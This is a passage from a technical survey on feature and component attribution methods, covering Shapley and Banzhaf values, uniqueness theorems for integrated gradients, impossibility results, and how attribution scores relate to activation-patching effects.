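The ten Banzhaf values add up to 0.02 although the metric changes by 1, so the Banzhaf value violates completeness. It belongs to a family called semivalues, which average a component's effects with weights that depend only on the size of the subset. Liu and colleagues argue that completeness matters little if the scores are used only to rank features. They retrained models without the top-ranked features and measured how much performance fell. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Their own method estimates a semivalue that gives more weight to the smallest and largest subsets.

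The number of runs subsampling needs depends on how the effects are distributed. Suppose one component has an effect of 1 and all the others have none. With p = ½, 100 runs bring the standard deviation of every score to about 0.1 or less, whether there are a thousand components or a million. If a thousand components each have an independent effect of 1, the same precision takes about 100,000 runs, because the other components' effects add noise to each score. In that case, sampling a single order would give all thousand scores exactly in 1,000 runs. Subsampling is therefore best for finding a few large effects among many components, which is how Kramár and colleagues used it. They also used the same samples to compute a statistical bound on missed effects.

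### Interaction indices

A score of ½ doesn't reveal whether two components are redundant or both necessary, but an interaction index does. For components i and j and a subset S of the others, it starts from

v(S with both) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is −1 in OR and 1 in AND. With more components, the index averages it over subsets of the other components. In terms of V, the index averages the mixed second derivative. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes this average as an integral along the diagonal for the Shapley interaction index and over the whole cube for the Banzhaf interaction index.

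These averages can also hide interactions that cancel out. In Marichal and Mathonet's example of a majority vote among three players, if the third player votes no, the other two must both vote yes to win, and their interaction is 1. If the third votes yes, one more yes vote is enough, and their interaction is −1. Both indices average these values to 0. The amount of computation is a problem here too, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) addresses this by computing the indices on a proxy for the original model.

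### Shapley values for attention heads

Some recent papers compute Shapley values for attention heads without patching the language model. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They sorted each head's attention patterns into clusters and trained a separate classifier to predict from these clusters whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Their Shapley values divide the classifier's prediction among the heads, so v(S) is the classifier's output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) takes the same approach with a classifier for OLMo-2-1B, a small language model.

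Katzy and colleagues then tested the heads by intervention, setting the outputs of selected ones to zero. They used 1,000 predictions the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. Removing a few heads gave a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions on the task of predicting the end of a line, but removing too many made every prediction wrong.

The gains came both from removing heads with the most negative Shapley values and from removing those with the most positive ones. A positive value therefore didn't mean that a head helped the model, because removing a helpful head should have made the predictions worse. The values did identify influential heads, since removing random heads or heads with values near zero led only to gradual declines. But a value's sign describes how the head's attention pattern affects the classifier's prediction, and it doesn't predict how removing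 the head affects the language model.

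## Which uniqueness theorems hold for neural networks

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, yet they often give different scores. Researchers have tried to justify one or the other with uniqueness theorems, which state that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms for every function in a given class. Whether such a theorem holds depends on the class as much as on the axioms.

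Sun and Sundararajan show that completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom determine every score if the class contains only sums of one-variable functions, such as x² + 3y. Linearity lets us score each term separately. For each term, the dummy axiom gives the other variables a score of zero, so completeness assigns the term's whole change to the variable it contains. If the class also includes xy, these axioms no longer determine the scores, which can depend on the order in which the variables switch. Similarly, a uniqueness theorem can hold for the cost functions economists study but not for neural networks.

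### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that his value is the only rule satisfying completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry for games in which each player is either on or off. Let v(S) be the output when the players in S are on, measured so that v is 0 when all are off. For any group T, let u_T be the simple game that outputs 1 when everyone in T is on and 0 otherwise. The proof has three steps:

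1. Write v as a weighted sum of simple games. The weight of a single player is its output alone. The weight of a pair is the pair's output minus the weights of its two members, and larger groups follow the same pattern.
2. Score each simple game, multiplied by its weight c. Players outside T are dummies, so they get 0. Players in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and completeness makes each score c/|T|.
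3. Add up the scores, as linearity requires.

For OR, the weights are 1 for x, 1 for y and −1 for the pair, so x gets 1 − ½ = ½. For AND, the only nonzero weight is 1 for the pair, so x again gets ½. The axioms determine every step, so at most one method can satisfy all four, and averaging over orders does.

The proof works whether v rises or falls as players join, so the theorem holds for neural networks once the experimenter has chosen v. But the theorem doesn't determine which v to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because each way of replacing missing variables defines a different v, the uniqueness result can't justify any particular version of the Shapley value.

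They also correct the claim, made in the 2017 paper that introduced the SHAP software, that a related set of axioms makes symmetry unnecessary. Scores computed by switching the variables in a fixed order satisfy the other axioms in that set but violate symmetry.

### Friedman's theorem

Because pixels and activations can take intermediate values, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no variable reverses direction along it. Integrated gradients uses one such path, while the Shapley value averages over n! paths, each of which changes the variables one at a time.

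The theorem assumes that the baseline is zero, that the cost function is smooth and never decreases as demand rises, and that no user's share is negative. The argument, sketched below, depends on the last assumption.

If two functions have the same slope in xᵢ everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on xᵢ, so the dummy axiom and linearity give xᵢ the same score in both. The score of xᵢ therefore depends only on that slope, and linearity makes it a weighted sum of the slopes at different points. The weights are never negative because the shares are never negative. By completeness, the weights for all the variables together describe a flow from the baseline to the actual values. This flow never runs backwards, so it can be split into monotone paths.

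*Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) gives a similar result for demands in whole units. Every method in this setting is a mixture of basic methods, each of which charges costs step by step along a chain of demands that doesn't depend on the cost function.

### Why the theorem fails for networks

Sun and Sundararajan wrote in 2011 that they suspected a similar theorem held for attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues stated it as a proposition in 2017, citing Friedman and reasoning that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

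Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the proposition is false. Attribution has to allow negative scores, but the axioms exclude paths that double back only if negative scores are forbidden.

For example, the product xy is smooth and matches AND at the corners of the unit square. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can first go once around the square and then follow the diagonal. Lundstrom and colleagues use this path with a slightly different function.

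| Part of the path | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 1), diagonally | ½ | ½ |
| Total | −½ | 1½ |

The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. But x gets a negative score even though raising x never lowers the output. A monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can't give x a negative score, because x never falls along the path and the slope in x is never negative. An average of such scores can't be negative either, so this method is not an average of monotone path methods. Going around the square a hundred times would give scores of −99.5 and 100.5, so the axioms don't limit the size of the scores either.

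A path that doubles back can also violate Sensitivity(a), which completeness guarantees only for monotone paths. For example, the function x(1 − y) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), which differ only in x. If the path goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1), the output changes only on the last segment, where only y moves, so y scores 1 and x scores 0.

### The repaired theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the function never decreases as any variable moves from its baseline towards its actual value. Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this new axiom together characterise averages of monotone path methods, for any baseline and for smooth functions that may rise or fall.

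The proof shifts and flips the variables so that the baseline becomes zero, then adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. For example, xy − 2x falls as x rises, but adding 2x gives xy, which never decreases on the unit square. Friedman's theorem covers xy because the new axiom rules out negative scores for it. The axioms fix the scores for 2x at 2 for x and 0 for y, and linearity lets us subtract these from the scores for xy. The resulting integrated gradients scores for xy − 2x are −1½ for x and ½ for y.

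Non-decreasing positivity is a reasonable requirement for input features, and single patches also satisfy it. But it excludes conductance, because hidden activations can reverse direction as the input changes.

Proofs about ReLU networks need more care because these networks aren't smooth. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap even in the original proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. The proof works if the function is Lipschitz continuous, as ReLU networks are, and has a slope at almost every point of the path.

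Lundstrom and colleagues extended the repaired theorem to networks that combine ReLU and maximum functions with smooth layers. A method that satisfies the axioms must use the same average of paths for these networks as for smooth functions, wherever it gives scores and almost none of those paths runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that, under a similar condition, if each ReLU is replaced with the smooth function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, the integrated gradients scores approach those of the original network as α grows. The condition fails for max(x, y) between (0, 0) and (1, 1) because the straight line between those points runs along the kink.

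### A conjecture about path methods

Lundstrom and colleagues also conjectured that, if non-decreasing positivity is not required, every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods whose paths may double back but cannot exceed some maximum length. The 2025 journal version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper does not report whether the conjecture is true.

The conjecture is false for smooth networks. One counterexample starts with integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), adds the mixed second derivative of the function at the baseline to x's score, and subtracts it from y's score. Linearity still holds, and so does completeness, because the total doesn't change. The dummy axiom holds because the mixed derivative is zero whenever the function ignores x or y.

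No average over paths of bounded length can produce these scores, because a path's score for a variable is at most the path's length times the steepest slope. The function sin(kx)sin(ky)/k has slopes of at most 1, but its mixed derivative at (0, 0) is k, which can be as large as we like. Non-decreasing positivity therefore excludes methods that don't follow paths at all, as well as paths that double back.

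### Symmetry and the straight line

The repaired theorem still allows many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas showed that this is also false. Symmetry applies only when two variables have the same baseline value and the same input value, so a method can satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others.

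Their example of such a method isn't always monotone, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give one that is. Each variable moves as

xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

as t goes from 0 to 1. Two variables that change by the same amount move together. If x goes from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to ½, the path is x = t and y = ½t^(1/4). For the product xy, this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each.

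Among monotone paths, only straight ones satisfy both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires the path to keep the same shape, apart from stretching, for all baselines and actual values. Symmetry makes the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) straight, so every other path must be straight as well.

Lerma and Lucas would keep the straight line unless there is a justification for abandoning it, and some researchers have since offered one. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace noisy scores to gradients picked up along the straight path. They use the model's gradients to choose a different path and prove that their method satisfies symmetry. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can produce flawed attributions. They instead follow geodesics,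 the shortest paths under a distance measure derived from the model. The uniqueness theorems don't cover either method, because choosing a path that depends on the network generally violates linearity.

### Four characterisations of integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four theorems that single out integrated gradients.

| Methods considered | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
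| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods, for functions with convergent Taylor series | A set rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The Shapley value, which averages over feature orders, also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, so the theorem in the top row excludes it only by considering single paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this restriction on the grounds that one path takes less computation, which is a practical advantage but not evidence that the scores are more informative.

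Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change. If the slope of F in xᵢ is never greater than the slope of G in xⱼ, then xᵢ's score in F, divided by the change in xᵢ, must not exceed xⱼ's score in G divided by the change in xⱼ. A variable that doesn't change must score zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with values of 5 and 1, the slopes in the two variables are always equal, so their scores per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives both variables 36 per unit, but the Shapley value violates the axiom by giving x₁ 34 per unit and x₂ 46. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or replacing the axiom with a version that doesn't use slopes.

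The rule for products of powers divides the output in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x¹⁰⁰y, where x and y are measured from the baseline and both rise by 2. Integrated gradients gives x 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. The equal split looks better to someone interested in interventions, because setting either variable to its baseline removes the whole output.

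### Uniqueness of the fixed-baseline Shapley value

Sundararajan and Najmi give one uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley, their name for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, and another for integrated gradients. Both assume linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry, affine scale invariance and some technical conditions. Adding demand monotonicity leaves only Baseline Shapley, and adding proportionality leaves only integrated gradients. Completeness is also necessary, because doubled Baseline Shapley scores would satisfy the other axioms.

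They derived both theorems from cost sharing by writing each attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues found an error in this step. The cost-sharing theorems require the resulting shares to be non-negative, which linearity and affine scale invariance don't ensure. With one variable, for example, the score F(x′) − F(x) satisfies both axioms but always has the wrong sign. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs the step, and both theorems then hold. For Baseline Shapley, demand monotonicity partly supplies the missing condition. If the function never decreases and a variable scores zero at its baseline, raising that variable can't make its score negative.

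| Axiom | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds |
| Dummy | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds |
| Affine scale invariance | Holds | Holds |
| Non-decreasing positivity | Holds | Holds |
| Proportionality | Holds | Fails |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Holds | Fails |
| Demand monotonicity | Fails | Holds |

Friedman and Moulin show that serial cost sharing, a third option from economics, satisfies demand monotonicity and caps each user's share when the goods are alike, but it is not scale invariant. That is a serious drawback in a ReLU network, where the scale of a neuron's activation is arbitrary.

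### Proportionality or demand monotonicity

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems to make more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. It does have one natural use in a network, which is scoring the inputs to a single neuron. A neuron computes a function of a weighted sum of its inputs, and for any such function, proportionality and affine scale invariance together make each input's score proportional to its weight times its change.

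Even there, proportional scores can be a poor guide to interventions. Suppose the AND function's actual inputs are x = 1 and y = ½, so that its output is ½. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to x and ⅙ to y. Setting either variable to zero removes the whole output, so both noising effects are ½, and the Shapley value gives ¼ to each. The proportional scores describe what happens when both variables increase together from zero, rather than when one of them is set to zero.

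Demand monotonicity is more useful for comparing prompts. Suppose two prompts differ at some layer only in one component's activation, and the metric never falls as that activation rises. A lower score for the component on the prompt with the larger activation would be misleading. The noising effect satisfies demand monotonicity but violates proportionality, so an experimenter who wants scores that behave like patching results has more reason to accept demand monotonicity, which favours the Shapley value.

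Neither axiom applies directly to most components, because a network's metric rarely depends on a simple sum or moves in only one direction as an activation rises. The theorems extend to other functions through linearity. For example, the proof for xy − 2x adds a linear function and then subtracts its scores. Anyone who doubts an axiom in the special cases where it applies therefore has no reason to accept the scores that the theorem derives from it for other functions.

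### Uniqueness in hidden layers

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the 2017 argument to activations in hidden layers. It adds the requirement that if a layer's coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along one of the new axes, that axis must get the whole score. The post argues that only integrated gradients meets both this requirement and the original axioms.

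The argument uses Friedman's theorem without requiring non-decreasing positivity, so it has the same gap as the 2017 claim. As stated, the rotation requirement also doesn't exclude the Shapley value. In the rotated coordinates with a baseline of zero, only one variable changes, so the Shapley value gives that variable the whole score too. To single out the straight line, Apollo Research would have to require the path to stay the same when the coordinates rotate.

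One commenter on the post rejects completeness, arguing that no sensible method can satisfy it. All the uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients and the Shapley value assume or imply completeness, so they do not apply to scores meant only to predict the effects of single patches.

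## What satisfying the axioms does not guarantee

The uniqueness theorems identify methods by their formal properties, but an experimenter also wants to know whether the scores predict the result of an intervention. The table compares the scores for OR and AND between the corrupted point (0, 0) and the clean point (1, 1). The gradient rows are attribution patching estimates.

| Score | OR: x and y | OR: total | AND: x and y | AND: total |
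|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Denoising effect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

Corrupting both variables changes the output by 1 for OR and for AND. Only the integrated gradients and Shapley value scores add up to this total, but they are the same for OR as for AND. No other method that satisfies completeness and symmetry can distinguish the two functions, because it has to divide a change of 1 equally between two interchangeable variables, whether they are redundant (OR) or both necessary (AND).

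The gradients match every single effect here but, like the exact effects, they don't add up to the total.

### When one list of scores predicts every patch

Some other list of scores might predict both the single effects and the joint effect. Let D(S), the joint noising effect of a set of components S, be the clean metric minus the metric with every component in S corrupted. Suppose the scores a₁, …, aₙ predict every joint effect by addition, so that D(S) is the sum of the scores of the components in S.

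1. If S contains only component i, then aᵢ = D({i}). The scores must therefore be the noising effects.
2. For any S, the metric equals its clean value minus the scores of the corrupted components. Each component contributes an amount that depends only on its own state, so the metric is additive over the components.
3. Conversely, if the metric is a constant plus one term for each component, corrupting S changes only the terms for S, and those changes add up to D(S).

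One list of scores therefore predicts every joint patch if and only if the metric is additive over the clean and corrupted states. Additivity means that every cross-interaction is zero in the decomposition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved. In an additive network, the noising effect, the denoising effect and the Shapley value are also equal, because a component contributes the same amount whatever state the others are in.

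No list of scores makes every prediction correct for OR, because x and y would each have to score 0 and their sum would have to be 1. The largest error is smallest when each variable scores ⅓, which makes all three predictions wrong by ⅓. For AND, the best scores by the same measure are ⅔ each, again with errors of ⅓. The scores add up to ⅔ for OR and 1⅓ for AND rather than 1, so minimising the largest error violates completeness.

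Networks compiled from programs come closer to additivity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and that each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component's output interacts with the information that bypasses the component only if some operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts.

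### Different behaviour with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about input features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether scores can reveal how a model's output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if it satisfies the completeness axiom, where the baseline output may be an average over a baseline distribution.
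- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

This definition of linear is weaker than the linearity axiom, which implies it when combined with the dummy axiom. Integrated gradients and SHAP with a random baseline have both properties.

The theorem also requires the baseline distribution to include values of the feature outside the tested range. In addition, the class of possible models must include some that show the behaviour in question inside that range and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

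For example, suppose a feature has the value 1, its baseline is 0 and the tested range is 0.75 to 1.25. Each row below describes a model whose only input is this feature, with straight lines between the listed points.

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.75 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.25 | Response near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | Rises |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | Falls |

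The output at 1 equals the output at the baseline in all three models, so completeness requires a score of 0. Lowering the output at the baseline to −4 would raise every score to 5 without changing how the models behave near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any behaviour in the tested range and any number, some model in the class shows that behaviour and gets that number as its score from every complete and linear method.

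### Why a test can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of scores as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across the models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it across the models for which the alternative is true.

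Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that, for every complete and linear method and every test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof uses two models with the same scores, one that rises and one that falls. Because the scores match, the test must reject with the same probability r for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r.

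The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, but some later papers misreport it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients satisfies both.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over models of the form axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs in 25% to 50% of the models. The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but this condition is missing from the statement of the result.

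### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies directly to two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, which means finding out whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as loan approval. The other is spurious feature detection, which means checking whether the output depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A score near zero doesn't support that conclusion without further assumptions.

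They tested both uses on five datasets of tables and three of images, training ten networks on each dataset. For each of 20 examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the scores predicted these changes. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline also affected the results.

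On the tabular data, some simpler methods did much better than guessing: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby points). On the image data, no method did much better than guessing.

These experiments are a fair test of how people use the scores, but a less fair test of the methods themselves. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide up the difference in the model's output between an input and a baseline, and the baseline may lie far outside the range that Bilodeau and colleagues tested. The scores could divide up that difference correctly and still predict the effects of small changes badly.

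### Narrower classes of models

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always detects whether a feature matters, if the changes are small enough. Their proof chooses the size of the change after fixing the model, and no single size works for every differentiable function. For example, the function Kz² has the same slope at z = 0 as a constant function, but with a large enough K it can rise by any amount over any distance. The claim does hold for models whose curvature stays below a fixed limit.

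Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the known prediction. An explanation is informative if it further restricts the outputs these models could give on a random sample of inputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
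|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions with limited slope and curvature, polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

SHAP fails for deep trees because its scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. The predictions of a deep enough tree can change at other points without affecting the scores. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-variable trees of any depth, although its scores correctly give each tree's contribution at the input.

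Limits on curvature or depth are necessary for these explanations to be informative, but they don't guarantee that the explanations are useful. In the positive results, an explanation counts as informative even if it only restricts the model's behaviour in a tiny region.

Scores at many inputs can support stronger conclusions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines dropping features whose average absolute score is small. It first constructs a counterexample in which all the data lie on a ring and one feature has a SHAP value of 0 at every data point, even though the model's output on the ring depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the outputs there cancel the feature's effect.

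They address this by computing the scores over all combinations of the features' individual values. A feature's SHAP value is 0 at every such combination if and only if the model ignores the feature across all of them. In practice, users can shuffle each column of the data independently before running KernelSHAP. A small average score then limits how much the output can depend on the feature.

### Asking the model directly

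The theorem also doesn't rule out running the model on altered inputs. A user can test whether a feature matters within a given range by trying random values from that range and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit change in the feature, and that somewhere in a range of length δ it differs from the original output by at least ε. The output must then differ over a stretch at least ε/L long, so each random value has a probability of at least ε/(Lδ) of revealing the difference. If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the difference is 0.01, this probability is at least 0.2, and a user who tries 11 values will detect the difference more than 90% of the time.

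The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten pixels under the same conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. Their formula assumes that the range extends on both sides of the point with the largest difference. If that point is at the edge of the range for every pixel, about 22 million queries are needed.

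### Internal components

Bilodeau and colleagues write about input features, so any conclusion about internal components is an inference from their proof. The proof uses additive models, for which a complete and linear method with a single baseline gives each variable a score equal to the exact effect of setting it to that baseline. If the corrupted activations are the baseline, the proof therefore gives no reason to doubt that the scores predict the effects of patching in those activations. But it implies that the scores may not predict the effects of other interventions, such as slightly changing an activation, if the later layers could compute a rich enough range of functions.

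Interactions cause a separate problem for patches to the baseline. Let f be the OR function and g the AND function, and consider

h = cf + (1 − c)g

where c is any number. Whatever c is, h is 0 at the corrupted point and 1 at the clean point, and x and y are interchangeable. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value therefore give each variable ½. The noising effect of either variable is 1 − c, which is 0 when c is 1, 1 when c is 0 and −2 when c is 3. A score of ½ is therefore compatible with any noising effect. The hypothesis-testing argument applies here too, so no test that uses only these scores can distinguish a noising effect of 0 from one of 1 better than guessing, if the later layers could compute either function.

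This argument doesn't apply to attribution patching or EAP-IG, because they don't satisfy completeness. It also assumes that only the scores are available, but an experimenter with access to the network can patch the component.

### Equally good models that disagree

A score can be correct for one model and wrong for another that performs just as well. Two features that are strongly correlated, or collinear, carry much of the same information, so a model can rely on either. Caraker and colleagues show that three properties of a feature ranking then conflict:

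- faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model trained in the same way
- complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties

The theorem assumes that, for any two collinear features, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking (the term is unrelated to the completeness axiom) must put one of the features first, and a stable ranking must use that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

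Consider a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, retraining the model with a different random seed could change the stated reason. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attribution rankings.

Their estimates of the size of the problem are less reliable than the theorem. For gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another, a simplified formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one appears in 5.26 times as many splits as the other. In their experiments, the ratio was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

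Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their absolute SHAP values. This makes the ranking stable but leaves equivalent features tied, so the ranking is no longer complete.

The theorem would also apply to rankings by exact intervention effects, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were calculated. It doesn't limit a ranking for one fixed model, since stability matters only for claims about other models. Its relevance to components is less clear, because a head in one trained network usually has no obvious counterpart in another.

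### Building attribution from simple functions

Another response to these problems is to abandon most of the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive, start instead with functions simple enough to score by intuition. These are indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They build the scores for a model as follows:

1. Choose how to score each variable for a single box.
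2. Approximate the model by a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there.
3. Use linearity to add up the scores for the boxes.
4. Let the boxes shrink, so that the sum becomes an integral of the model's output.

In their two-variable example, x scores 0 for a box if its value falls outside the box's horizontal range. Otherwise it scores the height of the box, because a tall box places little restriction on y. With both variables between 0 and 1, the resulting score for x is

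∫₀¹ F(x, y) dy

A variable can be scored by the model's average output with that variable fixed and the other spread evenly over its range, a quantity statisticians already use in partial dependence plots. At (1, 1), each variable scores 1 in OR and ½ in AND, so these scores distinguish redundancy from conjunction. However, they violate the dummy axiom. If F(x, y) = y, then x scores ½ although the output doesn't depend on it.

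Other rules for scoring boxes give other methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a classical theorem to show that if a method is linear, and small changes to the model's output everywhere produce small changes in the scores, then the method is a weighted integral of the output. The noising effect is one such integral, with a weight of 1 at the clean point and −1 at the patched point. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is another, since it is a weighted sum of outputs at the corners.

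Integrated gradients can give an input a large score even when changing the inputs barely affects the output. The function sin(k(x − y))/√k never exceeds 1/√k in size, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the integrated gradients score for x is √k. As k grows, the score grows without limit even though the function shrinks towards zero everywhere.

Users of the framework therefore choose weights instead of axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing weights that do well on an evaluation measure, such as the share of truly important features that a method finds. They acknowledge that this requires knowing which features are important.

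### Axioms as a filter

Defenders of the axioms can reply that axioms were meant only to exclude bad methods. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) similarly call axioms such as Sensitivity(a) and the dummy axiom meaningful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation. Some defenders claim more, such as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who write that the purpose of axioms is to limit a method's structure and ensure that it accurately tracks what each feature contributes.

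Axioms can also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct, and that axioms turn the dispute into a modelling choice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is more sceptical. It notes that researchers tend to choose different axioms and then conclude that only their own method satisfies them, and it regards none of the axioms as absolutely necessary.

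A choice of axioms is easier to judge once the user has stated the question the scores should answer. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which the first feature is the target minus some noise and the second feature is the noise. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers the target exactly. If the target is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are −2 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the first feature a score of −2 and the noise feature a score of 3.

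Haufe and colleagues object to the score of 3 because the noise is statistically unrelated to the target. But setting the second feature to zero while leaving the first at −2 does lower the output by 3. The score therefore correctly predicts the effect of that intervention on the model, although it is misleading as evidence of how the feature relates to the target.

When the goal is to predict the effects of patching, an axiom is useful for choosing an attribution method only if exact patching effects satisfy it. They satisfy Sensitivity(a) and the dummy axiom, but requiring completeness would rule out even the exact noising effect.

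## How the methods score against measured interventions

Researchers judge attribution methods by three targets, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Accuracy** is how closely each score matches the exact patching effect of the same component. Common measures are relative error and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when scores and effects lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.
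- **Ranking** is how well the order of the scores matches the order of the exact effects. Researchers use a rank correlation over all components, or the share of the top n that the two lists have in common.
- **Faithfulness** is how much of the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps the highest-scoring components or connections and corrupts everything else. A score of 0 matches the fully corrupted model and 1 matches the full model.

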